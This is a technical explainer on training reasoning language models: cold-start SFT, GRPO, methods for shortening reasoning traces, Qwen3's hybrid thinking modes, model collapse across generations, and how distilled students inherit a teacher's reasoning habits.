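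The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls R1's recipe the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model after pre-training, and says the larger Qwen3 models mirror it. The two recipes follow a similar order, with a cold start, RL on reasoning, more SFT and a final round of RL. But for the cold start, DeepSeek used traces from R1-Zero, which shares R1's base model, while Qwen used a finished reasoning model from its previous generation. The book also puts R1's cold start at more than 100,000 samples, but DeepSeek's paper describes only thousands.

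### Why Qwen kept the cold start small

Qwen used only a selected subset of the filtered responses, and it recommends keeping the number of examples and training steps low. This stage was meant to teach basic reasoning patterns rather than maximize scores immediately. Qwen was concerned that too much imitation would limit what the model could learn in the RL that followed.

The RL method suggests how this could happen. Both Qwen and DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt receives a score relative to the others:

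Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the successful approaches more common. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A long round of SFT could make a model follow its teacher's usual approach every time, and RL would then have no successful alternative to reinforce on problems where that approach fails.

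For the RL stage, Qwen chose problems that were new to the model, as hard as possible, and still learnable after the cold start. It used only 3,995 of them. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, so the cold start had left room for improvement.

But this result does not show that a larger cold start would have done worse, because Qwen reports neither the size of its cold-start set nor results for sets of different sizes. Dev1's weak reasoning after DeepSeek's small cold start shows the drawback of a small set, but RL then recovered most of the loss. A low score after the cold start is therefore acceptable if a long round of RL follows. DeepSeek's six small models had no such round, which is one reason to give them far more examples.

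After RL had improved the flagships, Qwen stopped using QwQ-32B to generate their reasoning data. The next stage used SFT to add a non-thinking mode, and training on another model's traces could have undone some of the gains from RL. Qwen therefore had the newly trained model solve the cold-start problems again and used rejection sampling to select the traces for this stage.

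## Shortening the reasoning and building models that can skip it

Long reasoning takes a lot of computation every time someone uses the model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 14,200 tokens per solved problem for R1 and 2,900 for GPT-4o.

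R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem to some extent. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easiest competition problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1. But DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still overthinks simple questions.

Spending the same number of tokens on many short answers doesn't close the gap. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers from GPT-4o, they totaled about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but the score barely changed. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate short attempts can't build on one another or correct one another's mistakes.

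### How much survives without the trace

R1 and GPT-4o are different models, so only part of the gap between them comes from reasoning. A hybrid model makes a cleaner comparison, because the weights stay the same and only the mode changes. These are the scores that *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for Qwen3-235B-A22B:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Non-thinking | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
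| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 40.1 | 85.7 | +45.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 37.7 | 80.3 | +42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
| MATH-500 | Easier competition mathematics | 91.2 | 98.0 | +6.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 |
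| Arena-Hard | Chat | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |
| RULER | Finding information in long texts | 95.0 | 92.2 | −2.8 |

With short answers, models keep nearly all of their score on MATH-500 but less than half on AIME 2024. The reasoning trace has no measurable benefit for instruction following or chat, and it lowers scores somewhat on RULER, a long-context benchmark. The Qwen team suspects that the thinking text interferes with retrieval.

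The programming difference is probably overstated. In non-thinking mode, Qwen used the benchmark's official prompt, which requires the model to return only the program. In thinking mode, Qwen removed that restriction.

A developer who wants cheaper answers can shorten the reasoning on hard problems or let the model skip reasoning where it doesn't help.

### Four ways to shorten a reasoning model

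*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes four methods that Moonshot used on its own reasoning model, which it calls long-to-short methods.

Model merging needs no training. Moonshot took a model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, and averaged their weights:

θ_merged = (θ_long + θ_short) / 2

The two models must have the same architecture, and nothing in the formula controls which habits of each survive.

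Shortest rejection sampling works because a model's correct responses to the same problem vary a lot in length. Moonshot sampled eight responses per problem and used the shortest correct one for SFT. This shortens responses to easy problems most. If seven of the eight responses are correct, the shortest may be far below the average length, but if only one is correct, the developer has to use it regardless of length.

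The third method trains on preferences. Moonshot again took the shortest correct response as the good example, but paired it with longer ones as bad examples. These were either wrong, or correct but at least 1.5 times as long. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β [ log p(s)/p₀(s) − log p(l)/p₀(l) ] )

Here s is the short response, l the longer one, p the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the model before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls when the short response gains probability relative to the long one. Unlike SFT, this method also trains the model to avoid the longer responses. This is risky because some of them are correct, and their extra length may include useful checks.

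The fourth method is a second phase of RL with a length penalty. Moonshot started it from a checkpoint with a good balance between accuracy and length. For a group of responses to one problem, it computed:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ as an additional reward. A wrong response receives λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise zero, so the model gains nothing by guessing quickly. Moonshot multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With an invented group of four responses and a weight of 0.5, the rewards are:

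| Length in tokens | Correct? | λ | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 4,000 | No | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 5,000 | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 |

The long correct response still scores higher than the short wrong one, and would at any weight below 2, so the penalty alone doesn't teach the model to prefer short wrong answers. However, Moonshot also cut the maximum response length sharply in this phase, which penalises responses that run over the limit even if they would have reached the right answer. On a problem that needs more tokens than the limit allows, every attempt fails and the model has no correct response to learn from.

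The penalty also slowed learning when Moonshot applied it from the start, so the company began its main RL run without it and added it later.

### What Kimi's short model kept

RL gave the best accuracy relative to response length. The resulting short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. *Kimi k1.5* gives the other three methods' results only on a graph, so readers can see the ranking but not the exact margins.

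Moonshot's full reasoning model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500. The short model scored 60.8% on AIME, the harder test, a drop of 16.7 points, but 94.6% on MATH-500, a drop of only 1.6. A still shorter version, which used about as many tokens as ordinary chat models, scored 88.2% on MATH-500.

Moonshot doesn't report a score for a comparable chat model trained without these methods, so the share of the gain from reasoning that the short model kept depends on which model is used as the baseline. On AIME, it kept about three-quarters of the gain if the baseline is GPT-4o's 9.3%, and a little over half if it is DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%. The second estimate is probably too low, because V3 had itself learned from R1's reasoning.

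The short model still averages 3,272 tokens, far more than a chat model normally writes, and much of its accuracy may depend on that remaining length.

### Training on answers with the trace removed

A simpler approach is to have a reasoning model solve problems, then train the student only on its answers, with the reasoning traces removed. The teacher's answers are more often correct than a chat model's because it reasons before answering. The student sees no traces, so it does not learn to write them.

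The result depends on how much working the answer contains. If the teacher's answer to the counting problem is just "20", the student has to do the whole calculation internally before it writes the first digit. If the answer is "15 + 10 − 5 = 20", the student can still work in steps, but the answer leaves out how the teacher first wrote 25, then found the double counting and subtracted 5. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly criticizes human solutions for often leaving out reflection and verification.

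The comparison by Boizard and colleagues in the first section suggests that this greatly reduces performance in open-ended mathematics, where students trained on short replies did much worse than those trained on traces. The short replies came from the teacher's non-thinking mode, so some were probably less accurate than answers written after a trace. Better answers might narrow the difference, but the student would still have no examples of recovering from an error. DeepSeek's experts for V3 were one way around this, because their blended responses kept some of R1's checking in the answer itself, although this made the answers longer.

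### Training on trimmed traces

Trimming keeps the trace but cuts parts of it, such as repeated checks, abandoned approaches and filler. There seems to be plenty to cut, since *ReasoningFlow* found that most erroneous steps never feed into the final answer. A trimmed trace for the counting problem might read:

> Half of the numbers, 15, are multiples of 2, and 10 are multiples of 3. Five are multiples of both, so the total is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20.

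This is shorter and contains no false statement. But a student trained on such traces has no example of what to write after a mistake like "That makes 25". The word "Wait" and the correction after it provide that example, even though they look unnecessary in a finished solution. The student seldom needs to correct itself on an easy problem, but on a hard one it probably makes several mistakes before it finds an approach that works.

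*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies in which self-distillation shortened a model's reasoning and lowered its scores. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees a hint such as the correct solution. The student writes a response and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in on-policy distillation. A teacher that has seen the solution is less likely to write "wait", "hmmm" or "perhaps", so training on its probabilities makes the student use these words less and leaves it less able to correct its earlier mistakes.

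Their own experiments also give reason for caution about gains in non-thinking mode. In one method they tested, the student wrote mathematics solutions with thinking off, and the teacher scored them with thinking on and access to the reference solution. Removing the reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the reported benefit came from transferring thinking-mode behaviour to a student that was supposed to answer directly.

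A model that scores higher without a trace may therefore have moved its reasoning into the answer. Qwen3-8B already does this to some extent, since it sometimes writes words like "wait" and "hmm" in non-thinking mode. To find out whether a method saves tokens, a developer has to count those in the whole output, not just those between the reasoning markers.

### How Qwen3 combined two modes

Qwen trained its flagship models to reason or answer directly on request, instead of compressing all reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls the training stage that teaches this thinking mode fusion. It is a round of SFT right after RL on reasoning problems.

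The training data had two parts. The thinking part was the model's own filtered solutions to the cold-start problems, so it mostly trained the model on what it could already do. The non-thinking part covered code, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, factual questions and role-play. Qwen checked the quality of these responses against automatically generated checklists and increased the share of translation to help with less common languages. Qwen does not say who or what wrote the responses, or in what proportion it mixed the two parts.

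Qwen marked examples with a `/think` or `/no_think` flag in the user's message or the system prompt. Every response contains the two reasoning markers followed by the answer, with a trace between the markers in thinking examples and nothing between them in non-thinking ones. Thinking is the default, so Qwen left the flag out of some thinking examples. In longer conversations, it inserted several flags at random and trained the model to follow the latest one.

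The empty block keeps the format identical in both modes and gives developers a reliable switch. In the notation of the first section, where r is the trace and a the answer, the two kinds of example train the same weights on two tasks:

Thinking: p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Non-thinking: p(a | x, empty r)

If a developer's program inserts the empty block itself, the model starts after the end of the reasoning and only has to write the answer.

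### A limit on thinking that nobody trained

Qwen found that, as a side effect of fusion, it could stop the model partway through a trace and still get a sensible answer. The user sets a limit on the trace, which Qwen calls a thinking budget. When the trace reaches this limit, a program inserts an instruction to answer now from the thinking so far because time is short, then closes the reasoning block.

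Qwen never trained the model on interrupted traces. It argues that a model that can answer after a full trace and after an empty one also learns to answer after a partial one. On four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, Qwen3-235B-A22B's scores rose smoothly as the budget grew, and Qwen expects further gains beyond 32,000 tokens.

The explanation is plausible, but Qwen doesn't compare the fused model with one that only has a thinking mode. Muennighoff and colleagues could stop s1 mid-reasoning and have it give its best guess, although they had trained it only on reasoning traces. Fusion may make interrupted reasoning work better without being necessary for it.

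A budget also cuts off the trace regardless of what it contains. If the trace for the counting problem stops just after "That makes 25", the model will probably answer 25, even though another dozen words would have led it to 20. Hard problems are most at risk because their traces are longest. A model that has learned to reason briefly can at least use a shorter method from the start.

### What fusion cost on hard problems

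Qwen tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages: RL on reasoning, thinking mode fusion, and a final round of RL on more than 20 general tasks. ToolUse and CounterFactQA are Qwen's own benchmarks. CounterFactQA tests whether a model detects a false premise.

| Benchmark | Reasoning RL, thinking | Fusion, thinking | General RL, thinking | Fusion, non-thinking | General RL, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
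| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

In thinking mode, the model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench over the two later stages. It gained 12 points on instruction following and 22 on tool use. The AIME loss is less than one question out of 30, but a small real loss is likely because Qwen averaged the score over 64 attempts per question and the coding score also fell.

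Qwen suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this to make the model more versatile. The table doesn't show whether having two modes also contributed, since a model with only a thinking mode might have lost just as much from the same general training.

The model also needed more training after fusion to switch reliably. On a test with flags placed at random in a conversation, it scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the final RL, which included rewards for obeying the flags.

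### One hybrid model or two separate ones

A hybrid saves memory because one model handles both modes. The files of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a later model of the same size, take up about 438 GB at full precision, so keeping a separate reasoning model loaded beside it would roughly double the memory needed. A hybrid can also switch modes within a conversation, and it can be distilled into a smaller model with both modes, as Qwen's flagships were.

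Yet Qwen gave up the design within three months. On 21 July 2025, after discussions with its users, it announced that it would stop making hybrid models and train separate models for reasoning and for direct answers to get the best quality, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The first new model only answers directly, and reasoning models followed within days. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, the software developer Willison (2025) described the split as a reversal of Qwen's approach in April.

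Willison noted at the time that the new direct model improved significantly on the April hybrid in Qwen's benchmarks. The new model had also had further training, so separation may not have caused the improvement. Qwen says on the large reasoning model's card that it thinks for longer than before, and recommends it for highly complex tasks. Some of its advantage over the hybrid may therefore come from using more tokens. Qwen did not publish a test in which a hybrid and two separate models received the same data and compute, so outsiders can't check the experience behind its preference for separate models.

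DeepSeek did the opposite a month later, in August 2025, when it replaced two separate models, R1 and the V3 chat model, with V3.1. DeepSeek advertised V3.1 as "one model, two modes", though its service kept two model names for developers, one for each mode. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* compares V3.1 to Anthropic's earlier hybrid approach.

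DeepSeek says in the model card that V3.1's thinking mode gives answers of similar quality to R1-0528's in less time. So combining the modes didn't prevent DeepSeek from roughly matching its previous reasoning model. But V3.1 also had new post-training and, The Decoder reports, 840 billion more tokens of pre-training, and either could have made up for a loss like the one Qwen measured.

DeepSeek used different teachers for V3.2's long traces and direct responses. This compromise lets a developer optimise each kind of teacher separately and still run only one model, although the student may lose some of the teachers' quality when it learns from them all together.

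### From a switch to levels of effort

By 2026, many reasoning models let users choose between several levels of effort, such as low, medium and high, instead of only turning reasoning on or off. OpenAI's o3-mini had this setting in early 2025, and Qwen compared Qwen3-32B with o3-mini at medium effort.

A thinking budget interrupts a trace from outside, whereas a model receives an effort level before it starts and can adapt its whole approach. Developers could train effort levels much as Qwen trained its flags, by pairing each instruction with traces of a suitable length, or they could penalize length more heavily at lower levels during RL. Companies with closed models seldom publish which method they use.

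A model could also decide for itself how much thinking a problem deserves, instead of relying on a preset effort level. R1 already uses more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, and DeepSeek expects that including token allocation in training would widen the difference. If a developer collects traces at a single effort level, the student will tend to learn that level's length for every problem. If the traces come from several levels, each one needs a label recording its level.

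## Judging whether repeated generations gain or lose ability

DeepSeek and Qwen both train new models on text generated by their earlier ones. A copy of a copy is usually worse than the original, so a model trained this way might not match its predecessor, let alone exceed it.

### Model collapse

The best-known evidence for decline predates most reasoning models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate the data for the one after it.

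Later generations predicted the original articles less well. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with odd text it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a model continuing a passage about medieval church towers wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

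Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1 in 1,000 solutions uses an unusual method, and a developer samples 1,000 solutions to train the next model. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies its data perfectly will never use the method, and neither will its successors. If the method survives this round, it faces a similar risk in the next. With fixed-size samples and no other data, this continues until only one kind of solution remains. A method's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, so a method that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. Real models also add errors because they are limited in size and their training is imperfect.

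### Keeping the original data

In that experiment, nobody filtered the text, and in the harsher version each generation's data replaced the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this replacement caused the decline. They pre-trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, since an equally large dataset of only new stories slowed the decline without stopping it.

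The researchers also prove a version of this result for linear regression. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, generation i adds at most about 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error. After ten generations, the total is 10 times the first generation's error with replacement and at most about 1.5 times with accumulation.

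A model can lose abilities even when its error stays bounded. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulating data kept producing varied faces but stopped producing details such as glasses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites similar work where retained data prevented complete collapse, and other work where feedback loops most damaged the representation of minority groups.

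Keeping the original data explains why a successor need not get worse. To get better, it needs information that its predecessor lacked.

### What a check on answers adds

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which an ordinary program can check. Its answers were correct to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, but training only on answers that passed a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy.

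The original model could already produce many more correct answers than it gave. At least one of its top 50 candidates was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but its most probable candidate was correct for only 19.2%. The check added the missing information about which candidate was correct.

The information in a verdict on whether a teacher's answer is correct comes from whoever wrote the answer key or the tests. If the teacher is right 30% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, each verdict carries −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits. At 90% accuracy it carries 0.47 bits, and on problems the teacher never solves it carries none.

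An imperfect check can be good enough. Let p be the teacher's error rate, φ the probability that the check keeps a correct answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or:

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a simplified task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the new model is always right below this threshold and always wrong above it. A teacher that is wrong 70% of the time would need a check that keeps every correct answer and fewer than 43% of the wrong ones. The exact threshold doesn't apply to mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model outperformed the old one even with a check that kept about half of the wrong answers.

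A stronger model isn't always a better checker. When Llama-3 selected among news summaries written by Llama-2, the result was about as good as random selection.

### How many problems gain a correct trace

Suppose a teacher has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and the developer samples eight attempts per problem and keeps the correct ones. All eight attempts at a problem fail with probability 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, so about 942 problems have at least one correct trace. The 8,000 attempts yield about 2,400 correct traces.

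In practice, a 30% average usually combines easy problems with hard ones. This invented set has the same average:

| Problems | Chance of success per attempt | Problems with a correct trace | Problems that drop out | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 200 | 0 | 1,440 |
| 200 | 40% | 197 | 3 | 640 |
| 200 | 15% | 146 | 54 | 240 |
| 200 | 5% | 67 | 133 | 80 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
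| 1,000 | 30% on average | 610 | 390 | 2,400 |

The developer still gets 2,400 correct traces, but they cover only 610 problems, and 60% of the traces come from the easiest group. More attempts would recover many of the problems in the 5% group but none of those in the last group.

Training on correct traces doesn't guarantee that a successor improves. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each of 7,500 training problems from a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model, then fine-tuned the same model on up to eight correct answers per problem. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new problems to 74.8%.

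The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on correct answers from the RL-trained version, and it reached 74.2%. Fine-tuning the RL-trained model on its own answers gave 74.4%. In this experiment, RL produced the improvement, and SFT transferred nearly all of it to the original model but added nothing further. A developer who wants each generation to outperform the last will therefore probably need to run RL again, as DeepSeek did after fine-tuning on its filtered traces.

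### Whether RL adds ability or only sharpens it

RL can make a model's outputs much less varied. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4B Qwen base model began 16 answers to a competition problem in 15.6 different ways on average. After RL, the average fell to 3.2, and the model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem".

Uniform openings are harmless in themselves, but a model can also stop finding some solutions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions over as many as 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. During one 450-step run, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1%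 to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

DeepSeek's 7B student, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more frequent, whereas distillation can add new ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed the first half of that conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argued that a base model given 1,024 attempts often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, a 32B model trained by RL stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. It showed no such advantage on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions.

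Lucky answers probably explain only part of the gap. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8B model to judge the reasoning, and such judges often miss errors that don't change the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems themselves and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the base model solved. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

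*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that RL made some of them solvable early in training, but more problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain.

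Kim and colleagues explain how such losses happen. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so the easier problems in the same batch determine how the weights change. Those changes can make correct solutions to hard problems, which are already rare, even less likely.

Chen and colleagues' remedy gives little or no weight to problems the model already solves. For problems with no correct attempt, it lowers the probability of the wrong ones. These are their results for a 7B Qwen mathematics model, in percent:

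| Benchmark | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | None (base model) | 64.5 | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5 | 86.6 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 | Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6 | 89.4 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | None (base model) | 7.4 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8 | 22.6 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Chen and colleagues' method | 9.9 | 26.2 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three questions. A developer who samples eight answers per problem to make traces would get correct ones for slightly fewer MATH-500 problems from the GRPO model than from the base model, as the Pass@8 column shows. Stopping RL earlier also helps. On two other benchmarks, continuing standard RL from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 by 0.4 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

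More recent experiments haven't settled the question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a 1.5B model solved 29 grade-school problems only after RL, but that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. However, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RL raised a 1B model's pass@256 on the same kind of problem from 94.5% to 96.9%. Problems this easy leave little room to detect a new ability.

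The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed SFT on solutions to the same questions, it only made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

Distillation doesn't automatically add abilities either. Kim and colleagues trained a student only on a teacher's answers to questions that the student could already solve at least occasionally. The student became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow meaningfully. The range did grow for DeepSeek's student, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in its 800,000 training examples. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a successor will gain little range from a teacher built on the same base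 model unless RL added something new to the teacher.

### When a model teaches itself with hints

Self-distillation tries to improve a single model by giving a hint to the copy that acts as its teacher. In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and on a 7B OLMo model. One of them, SDPO, shows the teacher a successful attempt at the problem and any error messages. Its developers had reported better coding results than with GRPO, but they had trained and tested on the same problems, withholding only some of the test cases.

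Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half of the problems out of training. After 200 steps, scores on those problems had changed as follows:

| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points with SDPO on the problems it had trained on. It kept most of that gain on withheld tests for the same problems, so it had apparently learned those particular solutions. Models trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem than those trained with GRPO. SDPO had a similar weakness on science questions. Training on chemistry raised the chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO, but lowered the average in four other areas by 16.6 points. GRPO raised that average by 1.6 points.

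The gains from the second method, OPSD, came mostly from the teacher's thinking mode, not from the reference solution. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's average math score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher was given the correct solution and to 44.6% when it was given no solution.

To find out why the hints helped so little, the researchers compared each method's updates with the direction that would raise scores on new problems. For the Qwen models, the updates from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed away from that direction. The comparison covers only the first small step, and OPSD did eventually raise scores. The study also leaves out newer variants of self-distillation and tasks without automatic checks. Still, it suggests that correct information doesn't help much if training merely teaches a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the answer.

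According to *DeepSeek-R1*, going beyond present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL, not just distillation. In rejection sampling, a stronger base model would help by solving some of the problems that now yield no correct trace, and RL could then make those successes common enough to collect.

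## Checking which reasoning habits the student inherited

A benchmark score measures how many problems a student model solves, but not what it learned from its teacher. The student may pick up the wording, structure, or length of the teacher's reasoning traces, or the ability to solve problems. All four tend to change together during training, so it is easy to mistake one for the cause of another.

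In the counting problem from the first section, "Wait" is an example of wording. Going back to subtract the numbers that appear on both lists is an example of structure, and a model can do that without writing "Wait". Length is the number of tokens in the trace, and ability is getting the right answer to a new problem.

### How researchers measure each kind

Wording is the easiest habit to measure, because a program can count words. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model used human-sounding expressions and logical connectors about as often as R1, whose conversational style DeepSeek had designed. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model used practically none before training. After SFT on about 4,600 traces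 from QwQ-32B-Preview, it used an average of 261 per AIME 2024 problem.

A distilled student may write sentences it would have written without the training, so counting sentences can't show which ones came from the teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled students new problems and computed the probability of each sentence in their responses under the teacher and under the student before training. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if it was much more probable under the teacher. In two of DeepSeek's small students, such sentences were more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. Wrong responses contained more sentences that had been about equally probable under both models and that training had made more likely. Distillation evidently also strengthens habits the student already had, including some harmful ones.

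Measuring a trace's structure requires judging what each passage does. Researchers can have a language model label the passages, or they can represent the trace as a tree of steps with jumps between them, as *ReJump* (2025) does. *ReJump* found that distilled models explored and verified more than their base models, but also overthought and forgot more. A distilled model could score lower than its base model on MATH-500 but higher on Game of 24, a number puzzle where trying many combinations helps.

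The average length of a student's reasoning matters less than whether it reasons longer on problems that need it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people need for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for reasoning models trained by RL but fell sharply in distilled students, which the paper describes as only mimicking length. That description is probably too strong as a general rule. The student trained by Li, Cao and colleagues wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 15,900 on the harder AIME, so it did respond to large differences in difficulty.

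Researchers measure ability by comparing the student's accuracy on new problems before and after training. To find out which of the other three produced a gain, they have to change one and check whether the gain remains.

### Corrupting the content or the order of the steps

Li, Cao and colleagues did this with 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. They made altered versions of the set and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each. Some versions changed the content of the steps. Others deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other traces, but kept the written solution that followed the trace. For another comparison, they used an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The last column averages four mathematics benchmarks:

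| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
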